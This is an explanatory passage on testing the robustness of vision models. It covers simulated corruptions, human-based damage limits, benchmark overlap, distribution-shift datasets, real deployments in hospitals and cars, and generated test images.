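The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), free software from the American company Kitware, lets testers define image damage by physical properties of the equipment or the air, which are more useful to an engineer choosing a drone camera than a level such as "blur severity 4". NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* lists focal length, aperture, pixel spacing and the share of incoming light that the sensor converts into a signal. NRTK simulates many of these effects with pyBSM, which models how light travels to the camera and how the lens and sensor affect it. Before buying hardware, a team can use these simulations to estimate the altitude at which turbulent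 air begins to impair detection, or to judge whether an 8-bit sensor would do instead of a 16-bit one.

In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis show the procedure on an aerial photograph. They ran a small detector, YOLOv11, on the clear image and treated its detections of 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle as the correct answers. They then ran the detector at 30 haze factors from 0 to 2.7. At zero, which leaves the image unchanged, it scored a mean average precision of 1.0, as expected.

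The score fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. Small objects disappeared first, many of them by the time the factor reached about 1.0. RichardWebster and Veenhuis concluded that flights in haze above 1.5 would need extra safeguards or more training. They attribute the survival of nearby objects partly to a depth map, which makes haze thicker towards the horizon. But their published code runs the sweep without a depth map, so it treats the scene as flat. The nearby objects more likely survived because they looked bigger.

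The score compares the detector's output on the hazy image with its output on the clear one, so a person it missed in the clear image does not affect the score. The score is also an average over the four types of object, so losing the only motorcycle lowers it as much as losing all 15 cars. A haze factor of 1.5 cannot be converted to metres of visibility until someone matches it to real photographs. RichardWebster and Veenhuis used a single image to keep the demonstration short, and they recommend a wider set for real tests.

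They also simulated up to 275 water drops on the lens. This curve was much bumpier, because a drop over a car matters more than a drop over an empty road. A tester should therefore repeat each setting with the drops in different places, since the apparent breaking point may otherwise reflect one badly placed drop.

### Physical stress in robot scenes

Haze and lens blur affect the whole picture, but many difficult conditions belong to the scene itself. A robot may have to pick up a clear glass, or find a spanner under a pile of tools. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, argue that noise and pixelation cover such problems poorly. They sorted the causes of difficulty by what determines an image:

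| Cause | Types of stress |
|---|---|
| Material | dark surfaces, low contrast with the background, busy textures, transparency, reflections |
| Viewpoint | unusual angles, objects cut off by the frame, small objects |
| Lighting | too bright or too dark, in the whole image or in part of it |
| Geometry | hidden parts, bent or folded objects, stacks, clutter |

The benchmark, from June 2026, has about 7,200 items. Wu and colleagues picked difficult images from existing collections, edited ordinary ones, and took or gathered new photographs. The tasks are to answer multiple-choice questions and to point to an object or draw a box around it.

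Of 16 vision-language models, the best, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1%, and the weakest, InternVL3.5-14B, scored 29.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, though OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since. No model scored above 28.3% on stacked objects.

These scores partly reflect strict marking. In the main results, a predicted box had to reach an IoU of 0.95, so a box two pixels off in each direction on a 100-pixel sign would fail. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, at 80.3%, but scored only 30.5% on locating a named target. Wu and colleagues also limited answers to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have hurt models that normally reason before answering.

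A low score doesn't show that the stress caused the errors, since the model might have failed on an easy picture too. The edited images allow a comparison because the same questions exist for the original pictures. Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1% when the editing made the scene harder, which is strong evidence of an effect. InternVL3.5 models fell only from 10.0% to 9.9%, but their scores had little room to fall, so ranking models by the smallest drop would put them first despite their low scores.

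One possible remedy is to repair the image before the model answers. Wu and colleagues built a system that predicts the type of stress, edits the image to reduce it and gives the model both versions. It raised a small Qwen model's score from 43.2% to 49.0%. Repairs can also increase errors. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a noise-removal filter in front of ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise. Testing only on noisy images could have made the filter look like an improvement.

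### Using people to set the limit

These tests don't establish how much damage a model should withstand. Fog can be thick enough to hide a car completely, and no model can be expected to recognize it then. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the level of damage at which people begin to fail and requiring models to perform reliably up to that level.

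They first needed a common scale for different kinds of damage. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that compares a damaged image with the original and gives 1 if the quality is the same. Their measure of visual change is

visual change = 1 − VIF,

or zero if the damage is invisible or improves the picture. This allows for the image itself, since extra brightness can ruin a pale photograph and rescue a dark one.

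About 2,000 people then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they showed a car. Hu and colleagues used eight types of damage and collected five answers per image. They sorted the images by visual change and looked for the level at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost on ImageNet photographs, that level was 0.84.

These limits were the basis for two requirements. When image damage is within the range that people tolerate, the model must be at least as accurate as it is on undamaged images. Its answers must also stay the same as often as they do when the damage is barely visible. A team can check the second requirement without labels.

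ImageNet-C's range of image damage does not match human limits well. Its most severe Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost are milder than what people can handle, while its most severe brightness changes are beyond what they can handle. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark's frost images and still fail on heavier frost that people see through easily.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the rule for passing was almost impossible to satisfy. ResNet-50 recognised cars with 99.5% accuracy on the original images and 99.1% on noisy ones. To pass, its accuracy on noisy images had to exceed its original accuracy by one percentage point, a margin calculated from the spread between batches of only 50 images. ResNet-50 would therefore have needed an accuracy of 100.5%. Allowing a small, specified loss of accuracy would make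 the requirement usable.

The limits also apply only to the task and images that people saw. On the tiny images in another dataset, CIFAR-10, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61. An inspector who studies each weld for a minute would tolerate more image damage than someone who sees it for a fifth of a second, so a weld-inspection system would need its own experiment. Human performance is also the wrong target for some products, such as a car camera that buyers want to work even when the driver can't see.

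### Counting one weakness several times

A model that withstands one kind of noise in ImageNet-C usually withstands the other kinds, so the benchmark's 15 corruptions are less varied than they look. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this overlap between corruptions. For each pair of corruptions, they trained three copies of a network, one on ordinary images and one on each corruption. They then calculated what fraction of its accuracy on ordinary images each copy kept on each corruption.

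Suppose the ordinary copy keeps 40% of its accuracy on both noise and blur. Training on noise raises this to 80% on noise and 60% on blur, while training on blur raises it to 80% on blur and 50% on noise. On blur, the noise-trained copy gains 20 points, which is 0.5 of the blur-trained copy's 40-point gain. On noise, the blur-trained copy gains 10 points, which is 0.25 of the noise-trained copy's 40-point gain. The overlap score is the average of these two fractions, 0.375. Identical corruptions score 1, and Laugros and colleagues set negative results to zero.

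They found large overlaps among the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. This helps explain the results of some training methods that aim at robustness. One of them, ANT, lowered ResNet-50's average corruption error by 21 points on the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation, but by only 5 on the other seven corruptions. Averaged over all 15, the gain is about 13.5 points. If those eight corruptions were a single weakness and counted once, the gain would be 7 points.

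Including eight measures of one weakness in a test can be reasonable. A security camera with a cheap sensor may produce noisy, blurred images every night and never record snow, so its owner should give noise and blur more weight than snow. The tester needs to choose that weight deliberately, and reporting each family of corruptions separately lets readers see the choice.

It is harder to correct for a corruption that the benchmark omits altogether. Laugros and colleagues found that two simple changes, a plain border around the image and a plain square over part of it, did not overlap with any corruption in ImageNet-C. Three of the four networks trained for robustness did worse on both than an ordinary ResNet-50. A team whose cameras collect dirt or sit behind a window frame would not have learned about this weakness from the mCE.

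### Training on similar damage

A developer can lower the mCE by adding blurred and noisy pictures to the training set. The product may improve if it will face the same blur and noise, but the score becomes a weaker measure of how it handles unforeseen damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and supplied four others to use during development, including mud or rain spattered on the lens. But their rule allows training on other distortions, and the overlap results suggest that this can bring much of the same benefit.

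A better check is to test on damage of a different kind. The makers of ImageNet-C-bar chose ten corruptions that look as unlike the original ones as possible, such as sparkles and checkerboards. Wang and colleagues ran many networks on both sets, and two of the results show why one set is not enough:

| | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| VOLO-D5 | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| MaxViT-L | 46.0% | 36.7% |

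VOLO-D5 wins on the original set but clearly loses on the other. This doesn't prove its developers trained on similar damage, since networks can have different weaknesses for many reasons. BEiTv2-L does well on both sets, with 28.6% and 25.5%, which makes it more likely that its robustness extends beyond the familiar corruptions. A company can run a similar test on a small scale by keeping one or two types of damage secret from the people who train the model.

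### Synthetic damage and real cameras

Simulated fog often covers a photograph evenly, whereas real fog hides distant cars more than near ones. Real photographs can also have several kinds of damage at once, as when a dark street produces both noise and motion blur. Some newer tests address part of this problem. ImageNet-3DCC, for example, estimates scene depth so that its fog thickens with distance. BEiTv2-L had a somewhat higher mCE on this test, 33.5%.

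Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, checked whether synthetic damage can predict failures with a real camera. They used 1,000 images that other researchers had already displayed on a screen, printed on paper and photographed under many lighting and camera settings. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it classified correctly when undamaged and ranked them by the probability it assigned to the right answer under synthetic damage. They then looked at the 20% with the lowest probability.

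| Method of choosing the riskiest 20% | Failures found, screen photographs | Failures found, paper photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic damage | 67% | 45% |
| Confidence on the undamaged image | 58% | 36% |

These figures are for the milder camera settings. A random fifth of the images would contain about 20% of the failures, so synthetic damage is a useful guide to where a model is fragile. But the model's confidence on the undamaged images would have provided most of that benefit on its own, and more than half of the failures on paper photographs were outside the chosen fifth. Photographs of a screen are also a poor substitute for weather. The experiment shows only which images are at risk, not that a model will have the same error rate in simulated haze as in real haze.

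NRTK's documentation advises users to present such results as signs of "potential sensitivity" and to use them to guide the collection of real images. In the drone example, the team could photograph the same car park on several hazy days, record the visibility each time and have people label the cars. If the detector fails at about the same visibility as in the simulation, the team has reason to trust the rest of the curve. If it fails in much lighter haze, the team should correct the haze program before using it to set a limit for flights.

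## Newly collected images and performance in use

A team can build a small test set of real images under a new condition by photographing a car park on hazy days and labeling the cars. Researchers have built much larger test sets of everyday objects, hospital slides, wildlife photographs and satellite pictures. Real images contain details that simulated fog leaves out, but the collector can't hold everything else fixed. The haze may come in November, when the car park is also darker and emptier. To interpret a drop in accuracy, a tester needs to know how the collectors chose the images and what else changed.

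### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images, by repeating, as closely as they could, the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

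The drop is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Researchers had also tuned models against the original images for almost a decade, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the old scores. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

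The new images were probably a little harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the candidate pictures that the workers had found easiest, accuracy returned almost to its original level. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the true drop is less than 3.6 points. Small choices about which pictures to keep can move a score by several points. A company that collects a foggy test set should therefore collect new clear-weather images in the same way, or it won't know how much of the drop comes from the fog.

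### Unusual views and hand-picked failures

Most photographs of a chair show it upright in a room, so a classifier can use the room and the pose as clues. ObjectNet makes these clues unreliable. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how Barbu and colleagues recruited people online to photograph objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the best models of the time scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The licence forbids tuning a model on the images.

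Viewpoint may not explain all of that drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that the classifiers had to name one object in a cluttered scene, while ImageNet pictures often show a single object. Some labels were also doubtful, but *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that a substantial drop remains after allowing for them.

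For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues collected pictures that a model got wrong. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet categories and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They threw out a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as a lynx for a Persian cat, and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, these steps cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, then 1,452, and finally 80.

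The finished set has 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly, compared with an estimated 90% for people. This is good evidence that different networks share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary photographs, because the images were heavily filtered. For example, the filter removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures before anyone picked the final ones. The score also doesn't show why the networks fail, because the images have little in common except that ResNet-50 failed on them.

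Scores on all three sets have risen a great deal. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced PEcore, which had the best ordinary accuracy in the earlier comparison with DINOv3.

| | At release | PEcore, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.2% for the best model | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet, 113 shared categories | 40–45 points below ImageNet | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-A | about 2% for DenseNet-121 | 92.6% |

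*DINOv3* reports results close behind PEcore's on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. PEcore scored higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet (85.4%), but the two scores aren't directly comparable because it chose among 113 categories on ObjectNet and 1,000 on ImageNet. With all 313 ObjectNet categories, it scored 79.0%.

The rise in accuracy on ImageNet-A looks especially dramatic because the dataset was filtered to keep images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while each extra point of ImageNet accuracy above ResNet-50's level came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A team that wants hard images for a current model should run the filter again with that model, since it may correctly classify images that a 2015 network got wrong.

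### New hospitals, places and years

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled with specialists in each field, is closer to the situation of a company that sells a model to a new customer. It collects ten datasets, six of them made of images, and tests models at hospitals, places or times that the training data did not cover. These were the scores of ordinary networks at release:

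| Task | What was new | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming wild animals | Cameras | F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Recognising treated cells | Laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Finding heads of wheat | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Naming land use from satellites | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
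| Estimating wealth from satellites | Countries | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |

A model may score lower in a new place because the task is harder there for any model. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some countries, which makes the heads difficult to separate. To account for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on images from both old and new countries and tested both models in the new ones. The second model scored 63.3%, so local training images could have prevented at least 13.7 points of the first model's errors. They did the same for the cells and satellite pictures. For the tumours and animals, they compared scores on different images, so some of those gaps may reflect differences in difficulty.

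These drops are also a poor guide to how much performance falls on average when a model is used in a new place. Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell sharply and left out others on which it did not, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different locations. A company can't tell from these results whether its own model will lose 20 points at the next hospital.

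### Accuracy on the line

Suppose a tester plots every model as a point, with its accuracy on old images along the bottom and its accuracy on new images up the side. For ImageNetV2, the points lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Each point gained on ImageNet therefore came with a gain of roughly 1.11 points on the new images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for similar linear relationships across more than 3,000 trained models. After transforming both accuracies to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, they found that the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in new accuracy for ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. On small everyday photographs, even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as modern networks.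 Training for longer or on more images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

Where such a line holds, the model with the best held-out score is usually the best choice for the new conditions too, though its accuracy there will be lower. This also means that a high score under new conditions may reflect general skill and no special robustness. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure called effective robustness, the distance of a model above the line:

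effective robustness = actual new accuracy − new accuracy predicted by the line.

PEcore's 85.4% on ImageNet gives a predicted score of 1.11 × 85.4 − 20.2 = 74.6%. It scored 80.2%, so its effective robustness is 5.6 points. The best model of 2019 scored 72.2%, only 0.4 points above its predicted 71.8%.

PEcore's figure depends on extending the line past the models Recht and colleagues used to fit it. A straight line also works badly near the top of the accuracy range, where it predicts only 90.8% on ImageNetV2 for a model with a perfect ImageNet score. Taori and colleagues instead fit the line after converting each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, a line fitted to the eight models that Recht and colleagues list predicts about 76% for PEcore, which reduces its effective robustness to about 4 points. That is still more than the roughly 2 points Taori and colleagues found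 for the best of the accurate models in 2020.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained on images altered to fool them, and scored each on the worst frame from short stretches of video. On one set of videos, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the training had also made them less accurate in general, and their accuracy on those worst frames was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable networks without it. Training against synthetic corruptions did not help much either, since effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

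### Where the line breaks

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data fails badly on the tumour images in WILDS. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. A laboratory that used held-out accuracy to choose among these models for the new hospital would be choosing almost at random. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and no one can tell from the familiar images which models depend on the stain.

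Other relations held only loosely. On the wildlife photographs, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among the others. Gaussian noise also broke the pattern on small photographs, but fog did not.

Models that are more accurate on old images can even be less accurate on new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour gave a weak clue to the digit, then gave some training images wrong labels. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on old images also did better on new ones, as usual. When many were wrong, this relationship reversed. It also reversed with satellite images, but not when the researchers stopped training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. A team with many wrong labels in its training data therefore has a particular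 reason to distrust a ranking of models by held-out accuracy.

A team can look for such trouble before it labels any new images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes running several models on both old and new images and counting how often each pair gives the same answer. If the pairs' agreement on new images rises in a straight line with their agreement on old ones, the models' accuracy usually follows the same line, and the team can use it to estimate accuracy at the new site. On the tumour and wildlife images, neither agreement nor accuracy formed a clear line. When that happens, the team needs labelled images from the new site to choose a model.

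### Large pretraining sets

PEcore was trained on 5.4 billion captioned web pictures before being tested on ImageNet. Its higher score on ObjectNet may mean that varied training helps a network handle new conditions, or the training pictures may already have included objects at the unusual angles ObjectNet uses.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that the usual calculation of effective robustness favours web-trained models. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on 15 million captioned pictures from LAION, a web collection. On four sets of new images, the LAION networks scored on average 5.96 points above the accuracy predicted from their ImageNet scores. But that prediction is too low, because the LAION networks were not trained on ImageNet and their scores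 there understate how well they handle pictures like those they were trained on.

Shi and colleagues therefore made a test set from LAION as well and predicted new accuracy from both scores:

logit(new) = a × logit(ImageNet) + b × logit(LAION) + c,

where a, b and c are numbers fitted to the results of many models. The LAION networks' average advantage fell to zero. With another web collection, YFCC, the choice of a single baseline even reversed the result. YFCC networks looked more robust when ImageNet was the baseline, and ImageNet networks looked more robust when YFCC was.

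*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) compares more than 650 pretrained models and finds that more training data reliably raises average robustness. A ResNet-50 trained on 780 times the standard amount of data had a robustness score of 0.74, compared with 0.504 for the standard version. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues, who accept that web-trained models can do very well on new images but argue that two ordinary test scores already predict how well they do.

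Their evidence has limits too. The method works only if the training data is known, which rules out most commercial models. It also left some gains unexplained. Larger LAION networks that Shi and colleagues downloaded kept a 7.5-point advantage on pictures such as paintings and sculptures, down from 39.8 points. A zero advantage doesn't prove that the training data contained the test conditions, though Shi and colleagues warn that the data may have contained similar or even identical pictures.

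The dispute hardly matters for an app that names furniture, which works if web pictures cover the odd angles its users will photograph. It matters more for a hospital, because stained tissue from its own laboratory is unlikely to be on the web. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable.

Robustness from pretraining can also disappear when a team adapts the model. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tracked pretrained networks as they were trained further on a specific task. Partway through, the networks were more accurate on new images than their accuracy on the original test set predicted, but this advantage was gone by the end of training. A supplier's robustness figures for the original network therefore can't replace a test of the adapted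 one.

Recent networks still perform worse on real pictures than on artificial ones. *PoseBench* (November 2026) tests whether networks can find pictures of an object in a matching pose. All ten families of networks were worse at ranking real photographs than computer-drawn pictures, by 21% to 40%. DINOv3 dropped by 24.1%, more than the 21.0% for its predecessor, DINOv2.

### X-rays from another hospital

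The pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals comes from *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from one or two of these sources, then tested them on held-out X-rays from the same sources and on X-rays from elsewhere. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on the X-rays from elsewhere.

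The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an area under the ROC curve of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of NIH's. To test the effect of this difference alone, Zech and colleagues gave every X-ray from the same source the same score, based on that source's pneumonia rate. These scores reached 0.861 on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays without using any information from the images.

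They then picked training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out X-rays. This is strong evidence that the difference in pneumonia rates caused much of the problem. As with the surgical ink, a random split of the original data would have hidden the problem, but testing on newly collected images from an outside hospital revealed it. The test still used stored X-rays, and no doctor acted on the network's answers.

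### Screening in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe visiting 11 clinics in Thailand to observe nurses using a Google model with patients. The nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and the model checked each photograph for damage to the retina. In earlier tests on stored images, the model had been about as accurate as specialists.

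In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as ungradable. Many clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs of the retina. Nurses had to refer patients with ungradable photographs to a specialist, often in another town, even when they saw nothing wrong in them. Slow internet connections added delays because each photograph had to be uploaded to a distant server.

Refusing to grade an image is safer than grading it wrongly, but accuracy calculated only on graded images leaves out refusals. A system that refuses 21% of images and correctly grades 95% of the rest gives a right answer for only 75% overall. A developer could have found this problem before deployment by asking a few clinics for every photograph from an ordinary week, including the bad ones.

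The earlier accuracy figures held up fairly well in *Real-Time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), which followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who reviewed the photographs caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The tests on stored images had therefore been a fair guide to how well the system would diagnose, but they had not shown how often it would refuse an image or how a refusal would affect the patient.

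### Breast screening with and without AI

Newer studies measure doctors and software together. *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared results for 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists examined each woman's images and could choose whether to use an AI system. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it. They called back about the same share of women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

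Because the radiologists chose when to use the system, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers did not fully adjust for. A Swedish trial avoided this by assigning 105,934 women at random. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced readings by 44%.

These results are good evidence that the two systems helped in those screening programmes. They don't measure how accurate either model was alone, because a radiologist could overrule it or notice something it had missed. A hospital with less experienced radiologists or an older X-ray machine might get a different result from the same software.

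### Driving in glare, fog and dust

Failures on the road usually become known through individual crashes. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million cars with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after four crashes in poor visibility, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华社, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). The software steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla had begun removing forward radar from its cars in 2021 and relied on cameras instead.

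By July 2026, NHTSA's inquiry EA26002 covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view in these crashes, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 that cites the news site Electrek. The inquiry had reached the engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. One was for test records, data and messages connected with an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us".

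Nine crashes are enough to justify an inquiry, but not to calculate a crash rate. For that, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars had driven with the software on in glare, fog and dust. To tell whether the software made crashes more likely, it would also need to know how often people crash in the same conditions without it. A crash doesn't show that the vision model failed, either. The cameras may have recorded too little for any model to use, or the model may have detected the hazard but another part of the software responded too late. The driver also had a chance to intervene.

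Working back from a crash to the tests that came before it is even harder. Tesla may never have tested the model in strong glare, or may have used glare that was too mild. It may also have found the weakness and released the software anyway, in which case the test worked and the decision to release was at fault. The crashes look the same in all three cases, and only internal records, such as those NHTSA has requested, can show which one occurred.

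A lack of serious harm on the road is weak evidence too. On the day it sent Tesla those requests, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing "low demonstrated hazard" (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). That finding is about danger to drivers, but a car that often brakes for a shadow on an empty road has a faulty detector or faulty software that acts on its output, even if nobody is following closely enough to hit the car.

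## Generating and searching for images that cause failure

Newly collected photographs usually differ from the old ones in several ways at once, and they may not include the rare conditions that make a model fail. A tester can isolate one factor by making images in which only that factor changes. To find rare failures, the tester can search a huge collection of images, or many possible changes to one image, for cases the model gets wrong.

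### Rendering objects in 3D

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents free software that tests vision models on realistic computer-generated scenes. The tester supplies 3D models of objects and a set of surroundings, then chooses what may vary, such as the camera angle, distance, background or object's surface. A search rule picks the combinations to draw. The software draws each scene, runs the vision model on it and records the answer, and a dashboard shows accuracy by object and by condition. Nobody has to label the images, because the software placed the object in each scene.

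The researchers tested ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, on 3D models of 16 everyday objects. In one experiment they covered eight of the objects with the skins of seven animals, such as a zebra and a crocodile. The new surfaces cut accuracy by 90 to 95% on pictures the classifier had previously got right, and its answers usually matched the surface better than the shape. A similar network stayed fairly accurate when a filter smoothed texture away, so a misleading texture seems to do much more harm than a missing one.

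Rendering can also reveal failures that occur only when two conditions combine, which testing each condition separately would miss. For example, ResNet-18 was generally accurate on an orange enlarged to twice its size, but it failed when the enlarged orange was in front of one sunlit mountain landscape.

Knowing which factor affects a model's accuracy doesn't explain why it does. Leclerc and colleagues rendered a coffee mug against 408 backgrounds and found that the classifier did best with skies and fields and worst with indoor and city scenes, where mugs are far more common. This is odd if the model relies on context. Counting the edges in each background suggested a simpler explanation, that the classifier had trouble recognizing the mug in busy scenes.

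The software changes only the chosen factor, so comparisons between settings are sound for the object it draws. But that object may be unusual. On a plain white background, the classifier recognised the 3D mug 13.4% of the time and the 3D bowl 17.5%, compared with 42% and 84% for ImageNet photographs of mugs and bowls. It recognised the 3D lemon every time, compared with 76% for photographs. The percentages for one digital mug are therefore weak evidence about mugs in general. Leclerc and colleagues report that their findings carried over to the physical world, and a team can check its own findings by photographing real objects in a few of the best and worst settings.

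### Editing photographs through their captions

A team that has labelled photographs but no 3D models can edit the photographs. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated this in four steps:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model rewrites one part of the caption, which may be the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (a painting instead of a photo). A filter discards rewrites that come too close to the label.
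3. An image generator redraws the photograph to fit the new caption, keeping as much of the original as it can. CLIP, the network that compares pictures with text, checks that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption.
4. The tester compares the model's accuracy on the original and edited pictures.

In one case, the edit turned the huskies pulling a dog sled into schnauzers, and ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled. Prabhu and colleagues ran the method on 15 ImageNet categories for which models are known to lean on context:

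| | Original | Redrawn with the same caption | One random word changed | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The second column is a control. Passing a photograph through the generator without changing its caption hardly affected accuracy, so the generator's style can't explain the drops. But the control can't rule out unintended changes in the edited images. When the generator turned a woman into a lifeguard, for example, it also changed her apparent gender and made her muscular.

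Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible in 95% of them. If ResNet-50 got all of the other 5% wrong, that alone would lower its accuracy by about four points, out of a total drop of 5.8. The average drop is therefore weak evidence of fragility. Single cases such as the schnauzers are more useful, because a person can compare the two pictures and judge whether the model should have handled the edit.

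### Keeping the rest of an X-ray unchanged

Editing by caption works badly on medical images because the generator has learned which features occur together. Most X-rays that show a chest drain also show a collapsed lung, so a generator told to remove the collapsed lung may also remove the drain. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) prevents this by marking two regions of the image, with an "edit" mask over the disease and a "keep" mask over the drain.

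RadEdit uses a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise in many small steps. It adds noise to the X-ray, then removes it. Inside the edit mask, the text "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest, guides each removal step. After each step, RadEdit restores the original content inside the keep mask. The area outside both masks may change slightly, which avoids a visible seam around the edit.

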